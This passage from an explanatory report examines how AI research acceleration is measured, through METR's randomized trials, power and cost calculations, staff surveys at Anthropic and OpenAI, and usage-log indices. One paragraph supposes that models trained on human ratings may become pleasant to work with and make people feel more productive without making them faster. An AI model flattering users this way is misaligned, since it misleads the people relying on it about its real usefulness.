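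### Trials in 2026

The 2025 slowdown result is now dated. Developers did most of the work for the study in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had just been released as a preview, and the jsdom maintainer did one task at a time instead of running several agents in parallel. METR estimates that AI research at Anthropic has also sped up a lot since then. The finding that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time is less dated.

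Some newer trials have measured outcomes other than speed. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work. A trial that measures only how long tasks take would miss this effect. Becker and colleagues had already pointed out that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Their tasks without AI would then take longer, and the measured speed-up would grow even though AI had become no more useful.

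METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot, run in late November, that tested work closer to research. Every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

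This design avoids the worst problems of the previous trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so heavy users have less reason to refuse to take part. Participants don't choose the tasks, so they can't hold any back. Counting only active working time also makes it clearer how to treat the hours when an agent works alone.

However, the pilot doesn't include a comparison with working without AI. The 1.8 is the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so it can't be compared with the 0.84 or 1.22 from the earlier trials. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot doesn't measure how much Opus 4.6 sped them up. It also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical goal, unlike much of research.

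The ratio also depends on how the slower group's progress levels off. If the Opus 4.6 group had made nearly all of its improvements by the fifth hour, Fable 5 users who reached the same point after 4.4 hours would have been only about 14% faster, but dividing the full eight hours by 4.4 would still give a ratio of 1.8.

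## What do trials cost, how small an effect can they detect, and how late do they report?

A trial that compares work with and without AI needs many tasks, because the time a programming task takes depends on much besides AI. The results of METR's first trial imply that tasks often took nearly twice as long as expected, or only a little over half as long, even after the analysis allowed for the developers' forecasts. Because the trial assigns AI to tasks at random, one group can end up with more of the tasks that take longer than expected, and the trial will then show a difference that AI didn't cause.

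### Statistical power

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial. By convention, they count an effect as detected if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen 5% of the time if AI made no difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. If the true effect is 1.96 standard errors, about half of trials will miss it, so the power is 50%. For the usual goal of 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would usually detect.

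METR analysed the logarithms of task times, so the calculation uses the same scale. A 95% interval covers 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, or 3.92 in all. For the first trial, whose interval ran from +2% to +39%, this gives:

standard error = (log 1.39 − log 1.02) / 3.92 = (0.329 − 0.020) / 3.92 ≈ 0.079

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.079 ≈ 0.22

Since e^−0.22 is about 0.80, a trial of this size reliably detects a cut in task time only if the cut is at least about 20%. The same calculation works for the two groups in the later trial, using METR's published intervals.

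| Trial and group | Standard error (log scale) | Smallest cut in task time usually found | Same cut as a speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 0.079 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 0.144 | 33% | 1.50 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 0.063 | 16% | 1.19 |

These figures were calculated by treating the estimates as normally distributed on the log scale and the rounded ends of the intervals as exact. The approximation seems reasonable because the midpoint of each interval on the log scale matches METR's estimate.

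The minimum detectable slowdown in the first trial was about 25%. METR was a little lucky to detect a 19% slowdown, because if 19% was the true figure, a trial of this size had only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the minimum detectable effect on the log scale would take four times as many tasks, or nearly 1,000. The trial could then detect a 10% cut. Only about 25 tasks would be enough to detect a speed uplift of 2, as long as developers didn't hold back the tasks where AI helped most.

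Small trials are worse at detecting a change in speed uplift than at detecting the uplift itself. If METR ran two trials the size of its first one, a year apart, the difference between their estimates would have a standard error of about 0.11. Uplift would have to grow by a factor of about 1.37 for the two trials to detect the change reliably. A company would need much larger trials to detect its researchers getting 10% or 20% faster with each new model.

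Researchers can also get more statistical power from the same number of tasks, as Becker and colleagues did by including the developers' forecasts in their analysis. They also tried a more balanced way of assigning the first 25 tasks, but dropped it because the developers' task lists were too short. More tasks don't always help as much as the square-root rule suggests. Based on the first trial, the second trial's 800 or more tasks should have reduced the overall standard error to about 0.044, but the published intervals imply about 0.058. Task times may have been noisier because the projects were more varied, or METR may have calculated the intervals differently.

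Some researchers doubt that statistical power should be a priority. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them and describing how AI changes what people do is more useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that reports make clear what an uplift experiment has enough power to show. For research acceleration, the case for describing behaviour is strongest while people are still learning how AI changes the work, but testing whether the speed-up has passed a certain level requires enough power.

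### The cost of a trial

The first trial's 246 tasks took an average of 2.0 hours each, or about 492 hours in total. This is consistent with the paper's report that the 143 hours of screen recordings METR labelled were 29% of the total. At $150 an hour, the developers' work on the tasks cost about $74,000. Calls, interviews and listing tasks took each developer less than five hours, adding at most $12,000.

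METR also paid three developers whose work it left out, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. It paid people to label the recordings and offered forecasters up to $50 or $100 each. Its own staff trained the developers, held check-in calls and analysed the data, and their time may well have cost more than the developers did.

A trial with four times as many tasks would cost nearly $300,000 in pay for task work alone. Recruiting developers could be harder than finding the money. METR got its 16 developers from 51 who filled in an interest form, so a trial with 64 developers might need about 200 to fill one in.

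Better AI could raise the cost further, as METR warns. Suppose a trial has 250 tasks that each take two hours with AI, and developers do half of them without it. If AI makes no difference, the tasks take 500 hours and cost $75,000 at $150 an hour. If the speed uplift is 5, the 125 tasks without AI take ten hours each, and the total rises to 1,500 hours and $225,000. Researchers could choose shorter tasks, but then the trial would leave out the long ones that people now give to AI.

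The hourly rate may also have to rise, since fewer people are willing to work without AI. If tasks in the second trial were as long as those in the first, 800 of them cost about $80,000 at the reduced rate of $50 an hour and would have cost about $240,000 at the old rate.

Better AI makes it cheaper to show that AI helps at all, because large effects take fewer tasks to detect. But measuring the size of the effect doesn't get cheaper, since distinguishing an uplift of 5 from one of 6 takes more precision than METR's first trial had.

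### How late the results arrive

Developers did most of the work for the first trial in February and March 2025, and the paper is dated July 12, so the results for most of the tasks were more than three months old by then. METR started the second trial in August 2025 and published its results on February 24, 2026, more than six months later.

New models arrived faster than that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of AI coding at a software company, lists the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 two months later in November, and Opus 4.6 three months after that, in February 2026. Many people saw both Opus models as large advances in agentic coding at release. METR reported its results after all three releases, and the best available model changed at least once during the period its estimates covered.

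The delay matters more when uplift is changing quickly. If speed uplift doubled every year, a four-month-old figure would be about 20% too low, even if the trial had measured it perfectly. That error is about as large as the smallest effect the first trial could reliably detect.

Most of the delay comes from scheduling and waiting. The 16 developers each spent about 31 hours on their tasks, less than a normal working week, but they fitted the tasks around their jobs, waited for other people to review their code and sometimes had their exit interview weeks later.

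Evaluators who test a model before its release have much less time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 to test its capabilities, and used five tasks. One aim was to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Ten days is too short for a trial like METR's first two, but an evaluator could run a trial in which each person spends eight hours on a fixed task, if it had recruited people in advance and the developer let them use an unreleased model.

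### Other designs and their drawbacks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method of its first two trials "now unreliable", and METR has suggested several replacements.

More people might follow the rules if trials were shorter and more intensive, and possibly better paid. It is easier to give up AI for two days than for two months, and the results would come sooner. But short trials leave out long tasks, and people who set aside time for an experiment may not work as they usually do. METR would probably have to keep paying by the hour. Becker and colleagues decided against bonuses for finished tasks because developers might split up tasks or lower their standards to earn more.

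Assigning everyone the same tasks, as METR's recent pilot did, stops people from holding tasks back and keeps differences between tasks from adding noise. But differences between people matter more, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. The tasks are also less realistic. Someone who has never seen the code before may gain more from AI than someone who wrote it.

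Fixed tasks can also be cheap. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes estimating how long each task would take without AI, then paying people to do it with the latest model. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. The post estimates that 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost about $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times that with specialists such as AI researchers. Nobody has to work without AI, but the measured uplift depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without it. A wrong guess matters less when comparing two models. If the guess for a task is double the true time, both models' uplift figures will be double what they should be, but the ratio between them will still be right.

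METR could also randomize whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects even more people would refuse to take part and the trial would have less power. Tasks done by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 15 tasks from one developer provide less information than 15 tasks from 15 developers. The number of tasks needed rises by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per person and *ρ* is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from differences between people. With 15 tasks each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the trial would need 2.4 times as many developers. The increase might be smaller, because Becker and colleagues found that developers differed little once the analysis included the developers' forecasts.

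METR's survey of technical workers asked how much money they would want in return for losing their AI tools. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away AI access for a month with some probability, so that the answers have consequences. This would measure AI's value in money instead of how much it speeds up work. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. If that means a month's salary, someone who earns $15,000 a month would want about $4,350, and paying 50 such people would cost more than $200,000. The price may still be a poor guide to how useful AI is, because employers get much of the benefit, so METR also suggests asking how much employers would want.

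### Trials inside AI companies

Large companies have run randomized trials of AI tools. The 4,867 developers mentioned earlier worked at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). But those trials used models weaker than GPT-4, and delaying access to a new tool is much easier than taking away one people already rely on.

For an AI company, the main drawback of a trial would be lost research. Suppose AI doubles the value of each researcher's work, and the company takes it away from 50 of its 100 researchers for a month. Those 50 produce half as much, so the company loses a quarter of its research output for that month. If AI multiplied the value of their work by five instead, the company would lose 40%. The loss would be largest when acceleration was greatest, and a company racing its competitors would be unlikely to agree to the trial.

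Chan and colleagues rate trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams as moderately feasible. Expert participants are expensive, and the researchers have to specify how people and AI will work together. Results are also hard to compare over time, because participants' skills differ from one trial to the next. If a company already has results from human experts on a set of tasks, though, testing AI alone on the same tasks costs very little.

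Staff at an AI company also share code, information and computing power, so giving AI to some of them affects the rest. This can bias the result in either direction. If researchers with AI build a better debugging tool that everyone uses, the people without AI speed up too, and the trial underestimates the gain. If researchers with AI send more code to colleagues without it for review, those colleagues slow down, and the trial overestimates the gain. People without AI might also get help from a colleague who has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants who know each other may share information, and that people in the comparison group may use AI tools outside the study.

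Sharing computing power could cause an even larger error. Suppose 100 researchers each run ten experiments a week, and their shared computers can't handle more than 1,000. Half of them get AI and now have twice as many experiments ready to run. If the computers divide their time in proportion to demand, the researchers with AI run about 667 experiments a week and the others 333. AI appears to double the number of experiments, but the total is still 1,000 and would stay there if everyone had AI. The company could avoid this error by randomizing whole teams and giving each its own share of computing power, but it might not have enough teams for a precise result.

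Randomizing when each team gets a new model would be more practical. Every team would have it within a few weeks, and the company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one during the wait. The trial would also measure only that advantage. To track uplift over several releases, the company would have to multiply the results, and the errors would accumulate. After four comparisons of equal precision, the standard error on the log scale would be twice as large as after one.

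So far, METR's work at Anthropic has relied on evidence that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment and used internal performance data, records of training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Even a successful trial might never become public in full. METR reports that, in that assessment, Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could easily include the results of a trial that showed which tools or ways of working helped researchers most.

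### From task time to research progress

Even if a trial measured time savings perfectly, research would probably speed up by less than the measured savings, as in Cotra's model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which gives labor slightly more weight than Cotra does. In this model, if AI doubles the work each researcher gets done and computing power stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

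METR's trials also measured only part of what developers do. Developers had split up their longer jobs, and one told Becker and colleagues that the tasks came "from the small end" of the usual work. The trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Most of the projects had little to do with AI research. Four of those METR named were machine-learning libraries, which accounted for 40 of the 246 tasks. A researcher at an AI company may spend much more time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean.

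Task times may miss some of the acceleration. METR points out that even an accurate estimate of how much more value each person produces would miss changes in how a company organizes its work, as well as research that AI systems do on their own. If an agent runs experiments overnight that no employee would have had time for, a trial has no human task to randomize. A trial of individual employees can therefore measure less of the acceleration as more of a lab's research happens this way.

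## How far can staff surveys be trusted?

Surveys can cover work that trials leave out, such as choosing experiments or supervising agents overnight, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. Their main weakness is that respondents must imagine how their work would have gone without AI. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged this even though they had just done nearly half of their tasks without AI.

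### METR's survey of technical workers

The 349 people in METR's survey included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever they, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. In simplified form, the value questions were:

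- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

Someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month, but the answers to those two questions disagreed noticeably. Using medians doesn't explain the disagreement, because the median of a set of reciprocals is the reciprocal of the median. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, since work is hard to divide among several people, but it found no clear sign that they were higher.

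METR also asked one of the value questions about other years, and the median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. Across all three questions, the medians for March 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 2, so changing the question's wording could move the result almost as much as a year of progress in AI.

Respondents recalled the March 2025 figure of 1.3 a year later, and they may have inferred it from how useful AI seemed to them by then. METR notes that the figure is close to the uplift of about 1.32 that developers in its first trial expected at about that time. But AI slowed those developers down, so the match shows only that the two groups had similar beliefs. The figure could still be right for the survey's respondents, who do different work.

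### Consistent answers can still be wrong

METR gave each response penalty points for oddities, such as giving two answers about value that differed by a factor of three, or reporting more experience with AI agents than with language models in general. It removed 10 of the 359 responses for having too many points. Only about a third of responses had none. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to 150% or more.

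The answers that remained were fairly consistent with each other. Consistency checks can catch careless or confused people, but someone who always overestimates AI's effect by the same amount will pass them. METR also points out that respondents may realize what the repeated questions are for and make their answers agree.

Looking at people's actual work is a better test, and METR tried this for the seven respondents who gave the most extreme answers. Besides the two whose public work convinced METR that they had overstated their gains, two described achievements that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

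METR confirmed none of the seven. This is weak evidence about the median, because the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to be too high. METR did not similarly check for people who had underestimated AI.

The answers to the salary question are also inconclusive. The median respondent said they would pay a lot to keep AI, as might be expected of people who are twice as valuable with it. But METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate what people earned, and some respondents named a price above their whole estimated wage.

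METR had also expected a larger gap between speed and value. It calculates that a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI can by itself raise someone's speed uplift to 3.9, even if building it took only a tenth of their week. The gap may have been smaller partly because some people were still thinking about speed when they answered the questions about value, which METR says is common.

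### Who answers, and what they already believe

METR found its respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though METR's staff and contacts replied at a much higher rate. It paid roughly 70% of the respondents an average of $200 each.

With a response rate of 2%, selection effects could be large. Suppose METR emails 10,000 people. AI gives half of them an uplift of 1.2 and the other half an uplift of 2, and everyone knows their own figure exactly. If 1% of the first half and 3% of the second half reply, METR gets 200 replies, 150 of them reporting an uplift of 2. The median reply is then 2 and the mean is 1.8, but the true mean is 1.6. In METR's actual survey, respondents who used AI more or had more experience with it reported more value. That could mean that practice helps,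 or that people who find AI useful use it more.

METR's own employees reported less value from AI than any other group, and METR suggests four possible reasons:

- They know that people in its first trial overestimated AI, and so give more accurate answers.
- They know about the trial and correct too far.
- They do different work from other respondents.
- They are less able to switch to the kinds of work where AI adds most value.

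METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, learning about the trial would presumably lead many other respondents to lower their answers too. But a survey can't show whether people have become more accurate or have just learned that a modest answer is the respectable one.

### Surveys inside Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its own staff about AI several times. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* reports that it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. They said they used Claude for 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. They also said that 27% of the work Claude helped with would not have been done otherwise. Multiplying 60% by 27% implies that about 16% of all their work was extra tasks. Such tasks are the main reason that speed uplift can exceed value uplift.

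Later surveys accompanied new models, and Anthropic reported the results in system cards, the documents in which it describes a model's abilities and risks.

| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times as productive |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 | Median uplift of 2, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Mean uplift of 2.5, ranging from 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, productivity | About 130 | Geometric mean uplift of about 4 |
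| Claude Mythos Preview, replacing staff | 18 | One said it already could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer |

With so few people, one very high answer can change the result. If a single person answered 8 for Opus 4.6, leaving that person out would lower the mean from about 2.5 to 2.15. The rise from 2.5 for Opus 4.6 to 4 for Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret because Anthropic asked different people and used a different average. For Mythos Preview it used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers. For example, answers of 1.3 and 8 have an ordinary mean of 4.65 and a geometric mean of 3.2. The rise would have been larger if Anthropic had used the same kind of average both times.

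It isn't clear what the 4 means either. Anthropic says it asked technical staff about their productivity uplift compared with having no AI, and that the answer is consistent with its own experience of the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, on which AI would be worth as much to the company as every technical employee working four hours for each hour they work now. The rest of the title says this would "radically shorten my timelines", meaning the author would expect very powerful AI much sooner. A speed uplift of 4 would be much less surprising, since it could come largely from building websites and dashboards.

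Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 4 made overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Cotra's simple model gives a similar estimate of 1.5 times as fast. The two differ more about how much uplift would double overall progress. Cotra's figure is about 10, whereas Anthropic thinks it would take about 40, roughly ten times what its staff reported.

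Anthropic also followed up on several major research contributions that staff credited to Mythos Preview in the first weeks of use. Each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked only at positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked. Still, the results are a reason to wait a few weeks before asking staff how much a new model helps them.

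Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June for its next Mythos model, no longer has a separate section on a staff survey. It does have a section on internal measures of AI research acceleration.

OpenAI seems to give staff opinion a smaller role. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), cited a general impression of acceleration among people at the company. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has a section on researchers' perspectives on AI use. OpenAI classes these perspectives, along with measures of research activity, as process, and classes code changes, experiments and its capability index as outputs.

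### The survey behind a risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

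Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR examined the survey in March and April 2026. The most serious criticisms in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concern the available answers and the respondents' judgement. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%, so staff who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as staff who thought it was 49%. A 49% chance would hardly support a claim that the risk was very low. METR also doubted that people could judge how AI affects their work, especially how much improved tools might help a model they had barely used.

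METR classed several other problems as minor:

- Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 18% of all employees might say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level.
- Anthropic used the survey's title and first line to tell staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy.
- A heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
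- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

Following up on only the high answers, or only the low ones, can bias a survey even if nobody pressures the respondents. Suppose eight people misunderstand a question, and four answer too high and four too low. If the company goes back only to those with high answers, it corrects four errors and leaves the four low answers, which make the model look less capable. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations and had no reason to think the company had pressed people hard to change their minds.

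However, one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the criticism when it updated its review.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the published evidence.

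The survey question also covered only part of the danger. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously before AI could fully automate research. Similarly, a model that can't manage an ambiguous week-long project could still save an entry-level researcher most of their time. Every employee could correctly say that the model couldn't replace a colleague, even though their own research had become several times faster.

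Anthropic ran the replacement survey again for Mythos Preview, with 18 people and no follow-up. One person thought the model already qualified, and four others gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen, as they did for Opus 4.6, if it had discussed the question with respondents. Leaving out the follow-up avoids the bias but leaves any misunderstandings uncorrected. Anthropic could have dealt with both problems by contacting all 18 people or by explaining the threshold more clearly beforehand.

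### Why answers are easy to sway

An AI company can't easily train a model on a staff survey, because each answer covers a person's whole job over weeks or months, and a few dozen answers provide very little to learn from. But companies do train models partly on people's ratings of the models' output. A model that is pleasant to work with may get better ratings and make people feel more productive without making them faster. This seems a real possibility, because some developers said after METR's first trial that working with AI took less effort.

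Staff at AI companies may also have reasons to give particular answers. Many helped build the models and may be proud of them, or own shares in the company, which could raise their estimates of uplift. Staff who know that a high estimate could lead to stricter safeguards or delay a release may give a lower one, while those who are worried about safety might give a higher one. Even if nobody lies, a small preference for one answer can have a large effect, because people usually have only a rough idea of how much AI helps them.

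Who is surveyed and what they are asked can almost decide the result. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the respondents were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and all three researchers work for OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and said whether AI would bring it sooner. A scientist who expected AI to save one month of the ten years would count towards the 98%. The answers are also predictions, so they don't show that AI has sped anything up yet.

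Self-reports can fall as well. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, as reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). AI tools improved a lot over that year, so the time they saved probably didn't fall that much. Different people may have answered, or developers may have started to count the hours they spent correcting AI's output. They may also have grown used to some of the help and stopped counting it as time saved.

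### METR's proposed repairs

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, to ask managers or people who study productivity, and to survey enough people. It also recommends that surveys like Anthropic's use more neutral wording and either include an option for a chance below 1% or let respondents give their own percentage. Companies should report how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had.

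Questions about value are more relevant than questions about time saved, but they are harder to answer. People can remember how long similar jobs took before AI. They have less basis for judging how valuable a whole month's work would have been without it, as the mismatch between answers to METR's own questions suggests.

Managers can compare several people's results over time, and some already have to decide whether AI is worth the money. How easy the work felt may also influence them less. But they see less of the work, and those who chose the tools may want to believe they chose well. They may also disagree with their staff. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. METR suggests managers as a promising source, but nobody seems to have checked their estimates against measured times.

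METR would also like to repeat its survey with the same people. This would make it easier to measure change, because someone who always reports double their true uplift will report 3 when the truth is 1.5 and 4 when it is 2, which still gives the correct growth factor of 1.33. It would also let METR compare the median forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what the same people report that month. Repetition works less well if people's bias changes, for example because they read about METR's trials or get used to AI. METR also wants to use the same questions inside several AI companies, which would make their results easier to compare. A shorter survey might help with both plans, since many respondents complained of fatigue.

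### Beliefs and the clock

Survey estimates of AI's effect on productivity have generally been higher than those from experiments. People may exaggerate, but the difference could also reflect improvements in AI. Most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when AI was much better. METR knows of only one study that measured both beliefs and actual times for the same people on the same work, its own first trial. In that trial, believed and actual effects differed by about 40 percentage points of task time, or a factor of about 1.5 in speed uplift.

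If METR's survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, their median speed uplift would fall from 3 to 2, and their value uplift from 1.4–2 to 0.9–1.3. It would then be unclear whether AI had made the median respondent's work more valuable. The same correction would lower Anthropic's figure from 4 to 2.7.

Staff surveys won't necessarily have the same error, though. The trial had 16 developers, who did one task at a time with the tools of early 2025. People who run several agents at once may find their own speed even harder to judge. But it is easier to notice that a job took an afternoon instead of a week than a 20% difference. A company could measure the error in its own surveys by timing staff on a sample of tasks and comparing the results with their answers.

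How much the error matters depends on what the survey is for. An error of a factor of 1.5 is nearly as large as the reported rise from about 2.5 for Opus 4.6 to about 4 for Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic is right that research progress would double only at an uplift of about 40, Mythos Preview was far below that threshold whether its true figure was 2.7, 4 or 6. Cotra's assumptions put the threshold at about 10, so a model that staff rated at 8 could be on either side of it.

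Surveys can also reveal things that other measures miss. METR (2026) learned by asking developers in its second trial that they were holding tasks back, which the task times could not have shown. Staff can explain which parts of their work have changed, what a model still gets wrong and what they now do that they wouldn't have tried before. Anthropic's 18 respondents said that Mythos Preview was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities and checking its own work. People can answer questions like these more reliably than they can estimate a multiplier, because they don't have to imagine a month without AI.

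## What do records of AI use show?

The company that runs an AI system can see how much people use it, though the users themselves may misjudge how much it helps them. Each session leaves a record of what the user asked for, how many tokens the model read and wrote, and how long it ran. These records cover nearly everyone, cost little to collect and are available almost immediately. They can show whether staff use AI for their work, but not whether research goes faster as a result.

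### How to build a usage index

A usage index reduces a huge number of log entries to a few figures that a company can follow over time. The usual steps are:

1. Collect the logs for a period and remove sessions that have nothing to do with research.
2. Have a language model assign each session to a task on a fixed list.
3. Decide how much each session counts, for example by its tokens, by the time it represents or by treating every person equally.
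4. Calculate each task's share, and repeat this in later periods with the same list and the same classifier.

The choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose ten researchers use AI for three kinds of task in a day:

| Task | Tokens | Researchers' time | Researchers who use AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 9 million (90%) | 20 hours (50%) | 8 of 10 |
| Monitoring training runs | 0.9 million (9%) | 10 hours (25%) | 4 of 10 |
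| Choosing experiments | 0.1 million (1%) | 10 hours (25%) | 10 of 10 |

Choosing experiments accounts for 1% of the tokens and a quarter of the time, and it is the only task everyone uses AI for. A company could truthfully report any of these figures.

Classification errors matter most for rare tasks. Suppose 1% of use is for planning, and the classifier recognizes all of it but also labels 2% of other use as planning. The index will show about 3%, three times the true figure. If the company then switched to a perfect classifier, planning would seem to fall by two thirds.

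### OpenAI and Epoch's six phases

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to help much with AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposed a list of more than sixty tasks in six phases:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
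- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and public services working.
- Analyze experiments, models and other people's work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggested that AI companies use such a list to classify their internal logs. OpenAI did so less than three months later, weighting by tokens. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring runs also grew a lot. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the tokens agents wrote.

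One explanation is that people still make the important decisions, as OpenAI says they do. But planning would have a small share of tokens even if agents did a lot of it, because advice to drop a project might take one paragraph, while the project's code might take thousands of lines. OpenAI would have to count decisions instead of tokens to tell how much of the planning agents do. The list may also become outdated. Epoch points out that AI systems might not need to write each other memos and could do research in ways that don't resemble the human process.

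Epoch also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic uses a very similar definition for work that Claude "leads". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

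This measures AI research automation, so Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the possible speedup. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising takes time.

### Spending and agent-workdays

OpenAI's two reports on research acceleration, from September and November 2026, give unusually detailed figures on how much its researchers use agents. The October figures below come from The Rundown AI's account of the November report.

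| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per researcher per day | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labor | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |

The dollar figures are what a customer would pay at list prices, not what the agents cost OpenAI. At $2,400 a day, use over a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000. In August, a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports $23,000 for the heaviest users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

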